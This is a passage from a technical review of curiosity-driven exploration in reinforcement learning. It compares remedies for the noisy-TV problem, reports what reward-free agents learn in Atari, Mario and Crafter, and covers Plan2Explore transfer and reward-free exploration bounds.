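Whether Schmidhuber's second reward, for improvement, solves the problem depends on how the agent measures improvement. No amount of training improves the prediction of a fair coin, so the agent should get no reward for watching one. But suppose the model predicts 0.5, the coin shows 1, and one training step moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards 1, to 0.6. The error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so an agent that measures improvement on the flip it just trained on gets a reward of 0.09, even though the model is now slightly worse at predicting the next flip.

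For a predictor this simple, the measured improvement is always 36 per cent of the raw error, since $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Rewarding improvement would therefore rank transitions exactly as raw error does. A neural network's predictions don't move by the same fraction everywhere, so in practice rewarding one-step improvement works better than rewarding raw error, but the agent still gets some reward for noise.

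Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid this by measuring improvement on outcomes that the model hasn't trained on yet. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates the world model at intervals. A second network, the error model $g$, learns to predict how large the previous version's error would be in a given situation. The reward is the difference between that estimate and the current version's error on the new outcome:

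$$r_t^i = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \text{MSE}_t.$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, MSE is the squared error averaged over its dimensions, and $g$ predicts the logarithm of that error. For the coin, both terms settle at $\log 0.25$, so the reward is zero. Because of the logarithms, halving the error gives a reward of about 0.69 whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.02 to 0.01. Hou and colleagues prove, assuming independent Gaussian noise, that the expected reward is zero exactly when the model gains no information. Without the error model, a single comparison can be negative even when the model has learned something.

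In a test with handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The method needs only one extra network. But like any reward for improvement, it gives slow learning almost as little reward as noise, so the agent may abandon a hard skill that it could have learned with more training.

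### Disagreement between models

Another remedy doesn't look at the outcome at all. In their 2019 paper, Pathak and colleagues train five world models from different random starting weights, each on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t^i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \lVert f_k(s_t, a_t) - \bar{f}(s_t, a_t) \rVert^2,$$

where $f_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ and $\bar{f}$ is the average of all five. In a new place the models have little to go on and give different answers. As data accumulates, each one approaches the average outcome, so they come to agree even if that average is a poor guide to any single outcome. If each model had seen its own 100 coin flips, their predictions would vary by about $0.25/100 = 0.0025$, a hundredth of the raw error.

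The agent still has to watch the coin for a while before this happens, and longer if the noise has many dimensions. The models can also agree on a wrong answer. For example, if all five are too small to represent how the keys move, they may settle on the same poor guess. The reward will then disappear and no longer draw the robot to the keys.

How much computation an ensemble adds depends on its design. Bhaskara and Wang object that several world models require substantially more computation than one, but Plan2Explore, the agent in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), has only one full world model. On top of it is an ensemble of small networks, each predicting one step ahead, which train in parallel and add little computation. Since their disagreement doesn't depend on what happens next, Plan2Explore can compute it in imagined rollouts and look for uncertain places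 before going there.

### Estimating the noise

A single model can also learn how unpredictable each transition is, so that the agent can subtract that amount from the error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give their network two outputs, a predicted next state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ and a predicted variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$. For a single pixel, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1})^2}{2\hat{\sigma}^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \log \hat{\sigma}^2,$$

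and the reward is the average over pixels of

$$(s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1})^2 - \eta\, \hat{\sigma}^2.$$

The network can reduce the loss on an unpredictable pixel by predicting a larger variance, but the logarithm penalizes doing so everywhere. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when $\hat{\sigma}^2$ equals the average squared error. For the coin that is 0.25, so with $\eta = 1$ the reward is zero. The Mario and Space Invaders experiments used $\eta = 2$, which would make the coin's reward $-0.25$. A negative reward encourages the agent to avoid noise, but also to avoid useful places that are partly random.

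The loss does not distinguish error caused by noise from error the network could still learn to remove. If the network fits the variance of a new transition faster than it learns to predict the outcome, it will treat learnable error as noise and the reward will disappear too early. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the subtraction will separate the two cleanly, and that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar states, which a curious agent is meant to explore.

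Still, the method did well in its developers' tests. In small grid worlds with four or six rooms, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. Agents rewarded for raw prediction error then visited far fewer places, while agents that subtracted the predicted variance were almost unaffected. In Mario and Space Invaders, the method outperformed the others tested when the noise action was available, but ICM and RND did better when it wasn't.

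Hou and colleagues got a much less favourable result for it when they compared several methods in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and returned a random observation.

| Curiosity reward | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) | Relative loss (%) |
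|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |

Inverse-dynamics features collapsed, as the argument about the remote control predicts. I would be more cautious about using the other results to rank the methods, because five runs per method leave wide margins of error. The noisy result for learning progress varied by about 15 points between runs, more than its lead over the ensemble.

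The variance-subtracting agent covered only a third of the cells even without noise, so something other than noise must have limited it, perhaps its settings. Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but without noise it covered far fewer cells than the ensemble, so it would be a worse choice in a predictable world.

### Curiosity about hidden states

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, reward changes in the agent's internal description of its situation. Their world model summarises each moment in a set of hidden variables $z_t$. Before the observation arrives, the model produces a probability distribution $p(z_t)$ from the past and the latest action. Afterwards it produces a second distribution, $q(z_t)$, that also takes the observation into account. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence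 between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$r_t^i = D_{KL}\big[q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big].$$

Training penalises the same divergence, which encourages the model to record only those details of an observation that help it predict later observations. If a wall changes colour at random on every step, its present colour does not help predict the next. The model can leave the colour out of $z_t$, so that seeing it does not change $z_t$ and gives the agent no reward.

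The experiment used a T-shaped maze. The left exit was close and gave a reward of 1. The right exit was farther away, behind an obstacle, and gave a reward of either 0 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 5. Tinker and colleagues trained 360 agents of each type for 500 episodes, with and without colour-changing walls near the left exit. The walls made agents rewarded for prediction error significantly worse at finding the better exit, and some of them circled near the walls. The walls did not impair the performance of agents rewarded for changes in hidden state.

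But these walls changed by themselves, and the colours didn't last. A television that stays on a channel until the agent presses the button again is different, because knowing the current channel helps predict the next frame. The model would have to record the channel, and every press would change $z_t$ in a way it couldn't predict, so the agent would probably get a reward each time. Tinker and colleagues did not test that case.

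### Conditional information gain

Ensemble disagreement has another flaw, which has nothing to do with noise. Plan2Explore scores each step of an imagined rollout separately. If the models disagree about one junction in a maze, a rollout that passes through it ten times earns ten rewards, although one visit might settle most of the disagreement. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, subtract what the earlier steps of the rollout already cover:

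$$r_t = \log\left(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}^\top \tilde{K}^{-1} \mathbf{k}\right).$$

$K_{tt}$ is the models' disagreement at step $t$, and $\sigma^2 d$ is a noise floor estimated from the ensemble's errors on its training data. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ measures how similar the pattern of disagreement at step $t$ is to the pattern at each earlier step. The matrix $\tilde{K}$ contains the same similarities between pairs of earlier steps, with the noise floor added to its diagonal.

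Suppose the disagreement is 4 at every step and the noise floor is 1. The first step earns a reward of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. A second step that repeats the same disagreement earns $\log(5 - 16/5) \approx 0.59$, and a third earns 0.37. A step with an unrelated disagreement would still earn 1.61. On pure noise the models' predictions eventually converge, so the reward falls to a constant, $\log \sigma^2 d$, and the agent has no reason to prefer one noisy place to another.

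Joseph and colleagues ran twelve tasks with five seeds each. In five of the tasks, the agent's actions triggered noise. On the three noisy grid-world tasks, ICM, RND and three other methods fell to almost no successes. Only Plan2Explore and the new reward kept succeeding, with the new reward doing better on all three. Ensembles are immune to this noise only once their models have trained on enough of it, although Joseph and colleagues describe them as immune "by construction". Plan2Explore's coverage fell when they added noise to a maze explored by a four-legged robot, as the ensemble's did in MountainCar.

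With the new reward, the agent kept nearly all its coverage in that maze. But a method that simply seeks varied states had about twice as many successes on one noise-free task, and another method beat the new reward on a noisy puzzle for reasons Joseph and colleagues can't explain. Removing the noise floor made no clear difference in the robot maze, so much of the gain there probably came from avoiding repetition. The computation grows with the cube of the rollout's length, which is negligible for the 15-step rollouts in these experiments but could become prohibitive over hundreds of steps.

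### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang want the agent to learn a world model that is accurate on everything it has seen. Their ideal reward for each step is how much the latest update reduced the model's total error over all past transitions. Computing this would require running the model on the agent's whole history after every step.

Added up over training, however, the sum simplifies. Suppose the model's error on a transition is 1 when the agent makes it, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 after the next three updates. The improvements are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and their total is just the first error minus the last, 0.8. With no discounting, the same cancellation happens for every transition, so the agent can collect each one's whole contribution at the moment of the visit:

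$$r_t = e_t - e_t^{\text{final}}.$$

The final error is unknown during training, so a second network estimates it. Bhaskara and Wang call this network a critic, though it estimates an error floor $b(s_t, a_t)$ and not a return. At each step the world model makes its prediction and the agent records the error $e_t$. The world model then trains on the outcome, and the critic learns to predict the error that remains after that update. The reward is

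$$r_t = e_t - b(s_t, a_t),$$

with negative values set to zero. For a coin with the error measured as plain distance, both terms approach 0.5 and the reward approaches zero. Setting the floor to zero gives Schmidhuber's raw-error reward, and using the single error measured after the update gives one-step improvement. The critic's advantage is that it averages over many visits and can generalise between similar states. It also has an easier job than the world model, because it only has to learn how hard an outcome is to predict.

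If the critic sets the floor too low for a noisy transition, the agent keeps returning, and the extra data corrects the estimate. Setting it too high for a learnable transition seems more dangerous, because the reward is then zero, the agent stays away, and the critic gets no new data there. Slow learning also causes problems because the critic trains on the error after one update. If a transition is learned slowly, that error is close to the current error, so the reward is small however much is left to learn.

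The test environment was a 30 by 30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the border and took 35,000 steps while the world model learned to predict a cell's pattern from its row and column. Bhaskara and Wang then measured the model's average error on the left half, over five seeds. Always predicting 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of about 7.07.

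| Reward | Final error | Late steps spent in learnable half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0 |
| RND on the pixel patterns | 6.84 | 1.3 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2 |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 | 42.6 |
| RND on states (row and column) | 2.22 | 52.8 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9 |
| True error floor, supplied by hand | 1.74 | 95.3 |

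The agent rewarded for raw error learned a model no better than a constant guess. Rewarding one-step improvement did worse than acting at random, as the coin example might suggest. Curiosity-Critic's worst seed (1.98) beat the best seed of RND on states (2.13), so its lead over that method is unlikely to be luck. It also learned faster, getting the error below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND. The critic's estimate for the noisy cells was within 5 per cent of the true floor by step 400.

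The visit-count agent spent more time in the learnable half than the random agent did, but finished with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang blame the time it wasted on noisy cells, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the result. The order in which an agent visits cells may also matter, since the model trained on only one cell at a time and could forget what it had learned about others.

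These results come from one small grid world that is easy in some respects. It has no walls, so even a random agent wanders into the learnable half. The world model receives clean coordinates as input, whereas an agent that sees only a screen would have the noise in its input as well. The noise also depends on the agent's location rather than on an action it can take anywhere. Bhaskara and Wang compared only rewards computed from a single world model, so they did not test Curiosity-Critic against ensemble disagreement, the remedy with the most evidence in larger environments.

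## What do agents do when curiosity is their only reward?

The video games in the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues showed no sign of the noisy-TV problem, so they were a fair test of what an agent does when raw prediction error is its only reward. Many of the agents learned to score points even though the game score was not part of their reward. Whether agents would do the same outside games depends on why they did it in these games.

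### Fifty-four environments

The study used 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which the agent controlled both paddles, a juggling task, a walking robot, and two mazes from the noisy-TV test, where the agent also had a task reward. The agents saw only the screen, and the researchers recorded the game score without using it in training. They trained each policy with PPO, usually on 128 copies of the environment at once.

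The curiosity reward was divided by a running estimate of how much its discounted sum varied. This kept the reward at a similar overall size as the world model improved, so the agent responded to how surprising one part of a game was compared with another.

They compared the four feature spaces described earlier on eight of the Atari games and Mario. Features from the variational autoencoder did no better than inverse-dynamics features or a fixed random network, and were less stable, so only the latter two were tested on the full Atari suite. Curious agents outscored an agent acting at random in 75 per cent of the 48 games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70 per cent with random features. Judged over most of the training period, the shares were 71 and 67 per cent. Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in 55 per cent of games, which is close to a tie. Random play is a weak baseline,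 but in some games the curious agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the game score.

In Mario, running more copies of the game in parallel helped a great deal. With 2,048 copies instead of 128, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues compared the two runs at equal numbers of training updates, so the agent in the larger run presumably had about 16 times as much experience of the game.

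They also trained agents on Mario's first level and then moved them to the second or third, still with curiosity as the only reward. Random and inverse-dynamics features both gave the agent a head start on the second level, which looks much like the first. Only inverse-dynamics features helped on the third, where the colours change from day to night. A random network cannot learn that the colour change is unimportant.

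In the juggling task, which had one paddle and two balls, the agent learned to intercept and strike the balls. The robot developed something like a walk. Its progress was hard to score because the usual reward measures distance along a track, and a robot driven only by curiosity may walk in any direction.

### How the end of an episode leaks the task

A reward-free experiment can accidentally give the agent information about the task. Most reinforcement learning code marks the end of each episode for the algorithm, and the return includes no rewards after that point. If the agent's rewards are always positive, it then has a reason to stay alive that is unrelated to curiosity.

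If the curiosity reward is 0.1 at every step wherever the agent goes, and the discount factor is 0.99, staying alive forever gives a total discounted reward of $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$, while dying ends the rewards. The agent will learn to survive even though no place is more novel than any other. In many games, the score mostly measures survival. Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for each step alive and 0 for dying is enough for a high score in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. If the rewards were negative, the agent would instead try to die as fast as possible.

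They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal. For a step on which the agent dies, the training target for the critic changes from the first of these to the second:

$$r_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_t + \gamma\, V(s_{\text{start}}).$$

Here $V(s_{\text{start}})$ is the critic's estimate for the opening of the next game. In the example the opening is also worth 10, so dying now costs nothing. If the opening had become familiar and was worth only 4, dying in a place worth 10 would cost about 6. Death is then, as Burda and colleagues put it, "to be avoided only if it is boring". (The RND agent's curiosity return carried on past "game over" in the same way.)

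According to Burda and colleagues, earlier experiments without task rewards overlooked that an end-of-episode signal can give agents an incentive to survive, so some of what those agents learned may have come from that incentive. Their own agents avoided dying even without the signal, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

The reset still gives the agent some information about the task, because a designer decided what counts as failing and that failing sends the player back to the beginning. An agent that can already predict the beginning well earns little curiosity reward there, so failing carries a penalty even though the reward function doesn't include one. Removing the end-of-episode signal makes the size of this penalty depend on novelty, as the experiment required, but the designer's choices still determine which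 events trigger it.

### Why games suit a curious agent

In Breakout, an agent rewarded only for curiosity can also earn points as a by-product, because breaking bricks scores. The longer the ball stays in play, the more irregular the pattern of remaining bricks becomes, and the harder it is to predict what the ball will do next. When the agent runs out of lives, the wall returns to its uniform starting pattern, which the model predicts easily.

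Burda and colleagues suggest that this is common because game designers are good at arranging challenges to guide players through the game. A player has to make progress to see new levels and enemies, since failing leads back to the same opening. In Mario, moving right leads to both unfamiliar scenery and the end of the level. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by rearranging a game so that progress led through familiar scenery.

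A purely curious agent never sees the score, so the score can't affect what it learns. If a second version of Breakout looked and behaved identically but took away a point for every brick broken, the agent would play both versions the same way, scoring high in one and terribly in the other. Its score therefore reflects both how well it explores and how much seeking novelty happens to earn points in that game.

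In ordinary Pong, pursuing curiosity only partly matches playing to win. As training went on, the agent's games got longer while its score levelled off, and Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising the number of bounces rather than points. This makes sense because winning or losing a point ends the rally and brings back a familiar serve. Curiosity rewards the agent for returning the ball, which any good player must do, but not for hitting it where the opponent can't reach it.

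When one curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually grew so long that the Atari emulator began to cycle through random background colours and stopped responding. Burda and colleagues describe this as learning to play the game without a teacher. It might be more accurate to say that the agent learned to keep the ball in play, since neither side was rewarded for winning.

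In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score in those games may have little to do with exploration, or that the agents may have explored badly, but they don't establish which. If the score has little to do with exploration, a better curiosity reward would not raise it.

Novelty would probably track score less closely in places nobody designed to be interesting. A kitchen robot, for instance, could get a large prediction error by dropping a stack of plates, while putting them away would soon become predictable.

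### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

People also explore when nobody gives them a score, so curious agents can also be judged against them. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (PNAS, November 2026), Lidayan, Du and colleagues had children, adults and agents play the same version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player gathers food and water, collects materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The game has a set of achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal. Dying wipes out all progress and starts a new, randomly generated world.

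The people could play for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no visible score. Children took a little over 1,300 actions on average and adults over 2,700. Each agent had a million steps, and there were 13 agents for each kind of reward. NovelD rewarded agents for moving from familiar to unfamiliar states, using RND to measure novelty. APT rewarded agents for visiting a wide spread of states. A third group received a hand-written task reward, mainly 1 for each achievement the first time it occurred in an episode, and a fourth acted at random.

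Adults explored best, beating both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on all five of the study's exploration scores, which covered achievements and how much of the map a player visited. NovelD agents did about as well as the children on everything except map coverage, but they took several hundred times as many actions. They also did better than APT agents on most scores. Random agents generally did worst, so a curiosity reward was useful in Crafter.

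Curiosity was less useful than the hand-written reward. Agents rewarded for achievements outscored the curious ones on most measures and matched adults on the average number of achievements per episode. That average is close to what they were rewarded for, so the result is unsurprising, but it shows that the learning algorithm could do better than it did with curiosity alone.

Lidayan and colleagues then measured how far each player's behaviour had served three possible intrinsic goals. State diversity is the entropy of the states visited:

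$$H = -\sum_s p(s) \log p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$. It is low for a player who stands still and high for one who divides time evenly among many situations.

Information gain depends on how often the player has tried each action in each state. If the count so far is $N$, one more try adds

$$\log(N+2) - \log(N+1).$$

The first try adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the hundredth about 0.01. The study averaged these gains over the actions in each episode, then over episodes. The gain is a stand-in for learning, not a measured prediction error. Unlike raw error, it shrinks with repetition even if the outcome is random.

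Empowerment measures how much control a player has over what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s).$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$, which measures how much one can learn about the action from the outcome. Empowerment is the maximum of $I$ over all ways of choosing actions. If chopping a tree yields wood and every other action changes nothing, the player can choose between two outcomes and has 1 bit of empowerment. With four distinct and reliable outcomes, it would be 2 bits. A button that switches a television to a random channel adds at most 1 bit, however many channels there are, because the player controls only whether the picture changes.

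Adults who scored higher on any of the three measures also reached more achievements. Among children, this held for state diversity and empowerment but not for information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing, and that children may be worse at guessing which ones will work. The information gain result for adults is less secure than the empowerment result, because the study's preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), found no significant link between information gain and human players' progress.

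The PNAS paper concludes that empowerment, alongside the other two, appears to drive human exploration, but the correlations are weak evidence for this. The study calculates total empowerment by adding up the values of all states, and a state adds little until the player has tried actions in it. Because the player's inventory is part of the state, someone who makes more tools passes through more states and gets a higher total, whatever their motive. The study did not train any agent to maximise empowerment, which would have been a more direct test.

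Adults also had knowledge that the agents lacked. None of the participants had seen Crafter, but according to the preprint, 54 per cent of the adults and 77 per cent of the children had played Minecraft. A player who already knows that wood can be used to make a pickaxe can make one quickly without having a better intrinsic reward than the agents.

The APT agents were rewarded for state diversity but ended with less of it than the other trained agents. They may have learned badly, or they may have found plenty of variety in scenery that the study's measure ignored. The measure described a state only by what the player was facing, the inventory and any gain in health, food, water or energy, and it left out movement. If the measure missed that variety, the problem is the same one ICM's designers faced with moving leaves, because a reward for novelty depends heavily on which differences count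 as new.

Children may also have explored partly by setting and pursuing their own goals, which neither NovelD nor APT gives an agent any way to do. In the preprint, Lidayan and colleagues looked at ten children who talked to themselves while playing. Those who stated their goals more often, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. The analysis was exploratory, and ten children are too few to settle the matter.

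Language-model agents can find things to do without a curiosity reward. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 coding agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each with no task. The agents climbed hills, built towers, laid out pictures in blocks and set up a game of bowling. They received no reward and their weights did not change, but the instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored. Their interests must have come from these instructions and the model's earlier training, so the experiment provides little evidence about what prediction error alone would produce.

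### An environment where error and value diverge

*Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, 2026) uses an environment built to separate novelty from value, which makes it a harder test than a game. The agent can take medicine, eat chili or take an anaesthetic. At each step it observes a two-by-two pattern of lit and unlit cells, along with readings such as pain, spice, energy and tissue damage. Medicine helps if exactly one of the top-left and bottom-right cells is lit, and otherwise it is poison. The same rule, applied to the other two cells, determines whether chili is good or bad.

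An agent can't tell from its immediate sensations whether a substance will help or harm it. In Li's test cases, medicine raised pain by 0.227 whether it was a cure or a poison, and the anaesthetic lowered pain by 0.320 but still did harm. An agent that sought comfort would therefore take the anaesthetic, and one that sought surprise would have no reason to prefer the cure to the poison.

Li's method uses the world model's prediction loss only to train the world model, and a separate part of the agent handles reward. Li argues that the size of an error shows only that something unexpected happened or that the model was uncertain. Whether the event was good or bad depends on what follows, such as whether the agent's readings recover or keep drifting from what the model expects.

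A fixed rule therefore looks at the model's errors over several steps after an action. If $n_k$ is the size of the error $k$ steps later and $K$ is the last step considered, the rule is

$$C = 1.35\,(n_1 - n_K) - 0.38\,\bar{n} - 0.75\,\max(n_K - n_1,\, 0),$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average error from step 2 to step $K$. Errors that die away give a positive value, and errors that last or grow give a negative one. Suppose one action leads to errors of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and another to errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Both sets add up to 1.6, so without discounting, a reward for raw error would treat the two actions as equal. The rule gives the first 1.10 and the second $-1.74$.

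The agent subtracts the value that would have resulted if it had started at the same point and done nothing. Another network learns to predict this difference, and the policy uses the network's predictions as its reward.

Li ran the medicine task 50 times and measured how often the trained policy chose the best action. A stricter test used five variants of the task, with values that came only from applying the rule above to the world model's own errors.

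| Reward given to the policy | Best action chosen (%) | Best action chosen, stricter test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Li's learned value | 97.9 | 89.7 |
| Learned value, trained on shuffled targets | 34.5 | 22.1 |
| None | 25.0 | 23.5 |
| Raw prediction error | 0.6 | 38.0 |

In the main test, rewarding prediction error was far worse than giving no reward, presumably because the harmful actions had less predictable results. In the stricter test, it was somewhat better than no reward. The same curiosity reward can help or do harm depending on how surprise relates to value in the task, as one would expect from the imaginary version of Breakout.

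Li's method also did better than prediction error and RND on two public test problems with the task reward hidden. In CartPole, where the agent must keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, its average return was 243, compared with 81 for prediction error and 62 for RND. In Taxi, where the agent must pick up and drop off a passenger, Li's method succeeded almost every time, while agents rewarded using prediction error or RND did worse than agents with no reward.

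However, these results don't show that prediction can supply value without a designer's help, because Li chose the rule's direction in advance, on the theory that organisms try to keep their surroundings predictable. The rule still picked the same best action more than 92 per cent of the time when Li varied the coefficients but kept the direction, and never picked it when Li reversed the sign. Li claims only that the environment supplies no reward, not that the agent has no evaluator.

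The rule suits CartPole well because a balanced pole is more predictable than a falling one. It seems less suited to exploration, because entering an unfamiliar place would cause persistent prediction errors, which the rule penalizes. The stricter test didn't require the agent to find new experiences on its own, since each run began with a phase that made it try actions across the range of situations.

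## Does reward-free exploration prepare an agent for later tasks?

A purely curious agent would score badly in the version of Breakout that takes away points for broken bricks, but it would still learn how the ball bounces. If it then received the scoring rule, it could use what it had learned about the ball to play for a high score. Exploration need not be useful in itself, as long as it produces data and a world model that help with later tasks.

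### Explore first, get the task later

Reward-free exploration has two phases. In the first, the agent acts without a task reward and stores what happens. In the second, it receives a reward function and must find a policy that scores well. One period of exploration can then be used for many tasks, or for many versions of one task. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers often adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want. Ordinary reinforcement learning would require new data after each adjustment.

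In zero-shot evaluation, the agent gets no steps in the environment after it receives the task. It can still train for as long as necessary, but only on stored experience and in its world model. In few-shot evaluation, it also gets a limited number of real steps with the task reward, which can be several hundred thousand.

Both kinds of evaluation need a task reward, so the scheme only postpones designing one. But the reward no longer has to guide exploration. For example, a reward of 1 for opening the lock may be enough for an agent whose stored attempts already include a success.

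### Plan2Explore, step by step

Plan2Explore, the agent in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, learns from camera images and takes its curiosity reward from ensemble disagreement. It begins with a few episodes of random actions and then repeats four steps:

1. Train the world model on all stored experience. An encoder compresses each image into features, and a recurrent network combines these with the past into a latent state, a compact description of the situation. The model learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action, without seeing the next image.
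2. Train five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the latent state and the action.
3. Train the exploration policy in imagined rollouts. The world model starts from a latent state in stored experience, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next latent state, and so on. The reward at each imagined step is the variance of the five networks' predictions.
4. Run the policy in the real environment and add the new experience to the store.

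The rollouts are short, 15 steps in the Dreamer-based agent that Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) describe in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*. A critic estimates everything that would come afterwards, so in its simplest form the return for an imagined rollout is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{14} r_{t+14} + \gamma^{15}\, V(s_{t+15}).$$

Dreamer averages this with versions that switch to the critic's estimate earlier. If every step gives the same reward and $\gamma = 0.997$, the 15 imagined steps supply only about 4 per cent of the return. The critic supplies the rest, which is how such short rollouts can train behaviour that is rewarded hundreds of steps later. But this also makes training depend heavily on the critic, which itself trains on imagined rollouts.

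Plan2Explore can seek out novel states before visiting them by imagining where its actions would lead. It rewards disagreement among predictions, which it can compute without observing the outcome, so it can score an action it has never taken. An agent rewarded for measured prediction error has to reach a place before it can compute the reward. By the time its policy has learned to return, the model has trained on that place and much of the novelty is gone.

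Suppose the agent has reached position 8 of the lock but has tried neither choice there. The world model can predict the seven right choices that lead to position 8, but its five networks make different predictions about what happens next. The policy can therefore learn, without taking any real steps, to reach position 8 and try a choice there. It can't plan much further, because the model's predictions beyond that point are guesses. The agent has to alternate between imagining and acting, and the part of the lock it can predict grows by about one position at a time.

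When given a task, the agent applies the reward function to its stored experience and trains a reward predictor on the results. It then trains a new policy and critic in imagination, using the predicted task reward instead of disagreement. Training ends there for zero-shot evaluation, but for few-shot evaluation the agent adds new episodes to its stored experience and repeats the process.

### How well Plan2Explore transferred

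The tests used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as walking, hopping and balancing a pole. The best possible score is about 1,000. The agents explored for 3.5 million steps before zero-shot evaluation. For few-shot evaluation, they explored for 1 million steps and then received the task reward for another 150,000. Dreamer received the task reward throughout.

| How the agent explored | Zero-shot, 20 tasks | Few-shot, 8 tasks |
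|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error, same world model | 489 | 538 |
| Disagreement, planning one step ahead | not reported | 259 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Task reward throughout (Dreamer) | 695 | 700 |

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* describes Plan2Explore as almost matching Dreamer, the agent that had rewards. That is fair for Plan2Explore's few-shot average, which is 92 per cent of Dreamer's, but generous for its zero-shot average, which is 81 per cent. The zero-shot gap was much larger on some tasks, such as walking with four legs, where Plan2Explore scored 183 and Dreamer 921. Random actions did better than Plan2Explore on four of the twenty tasks, three of which involve a robot finger turning an object.

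Planning seems to have mattered more than the choice of curiosity reward. Replacing disagreement with prediction error lowered the score in the few-shot test by 106 points, while limiting the agent to planning one step ahead lowered it by 385. The prediction-error agent could still plan because an extra network learned to predict the error, which allowed its policy to train in imagination too.

A further test compared data collected while learning a task with data collected without rewards. One Dreamer agent collected data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward. Its world model was then tested, without new data, on running backward and flipping in either direction. It did about as badly as a model built from random exploration, even at running backward, while Plan2Explore did well on all three tasks. A task reward can therefore make an agent's experience too narrow for other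 tasks, although the test used only one simulated body and three runs per method.

### What the theory guarantees

Jin and colleagues asked how much exploration is enough for any later task. Their environment has $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. They proved that, with a probability chosen in advance, their algorithm collects enough data to compute a policy whose expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, for every reward function at once. Someone could even choose each new reward after seeing how the agent did on the last. The number of episodes grows no faster than

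$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less when $\epsilon$ is small.

For each state and time step, the algorithm defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise, and learns policies that collect it. It then gathers data with a mixture of all these policies, estimates the transition probabilities, and uses the estimates to plan. It can neglect any state that no policy reaches often, because that state can't add much to any policy's return. The algorithm doesn't use prediction error, so the theorem supports reward-free exploration in general rather than curiosity in particular.

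Later work reduced $H^5$ to $H^4$ and then to $H^3$. As *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the original algorithm wasted episodes because it learned to reach only one state at a time. One improved algorithm instead gives a bonus of $1/n$, rather than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$, for an action the agent has tried $n$ times in the same state. Ridel and Cohen (2026) then proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that, if the environment's dynamics may differ from one step of the episode to the next, no algorithm can improve on $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

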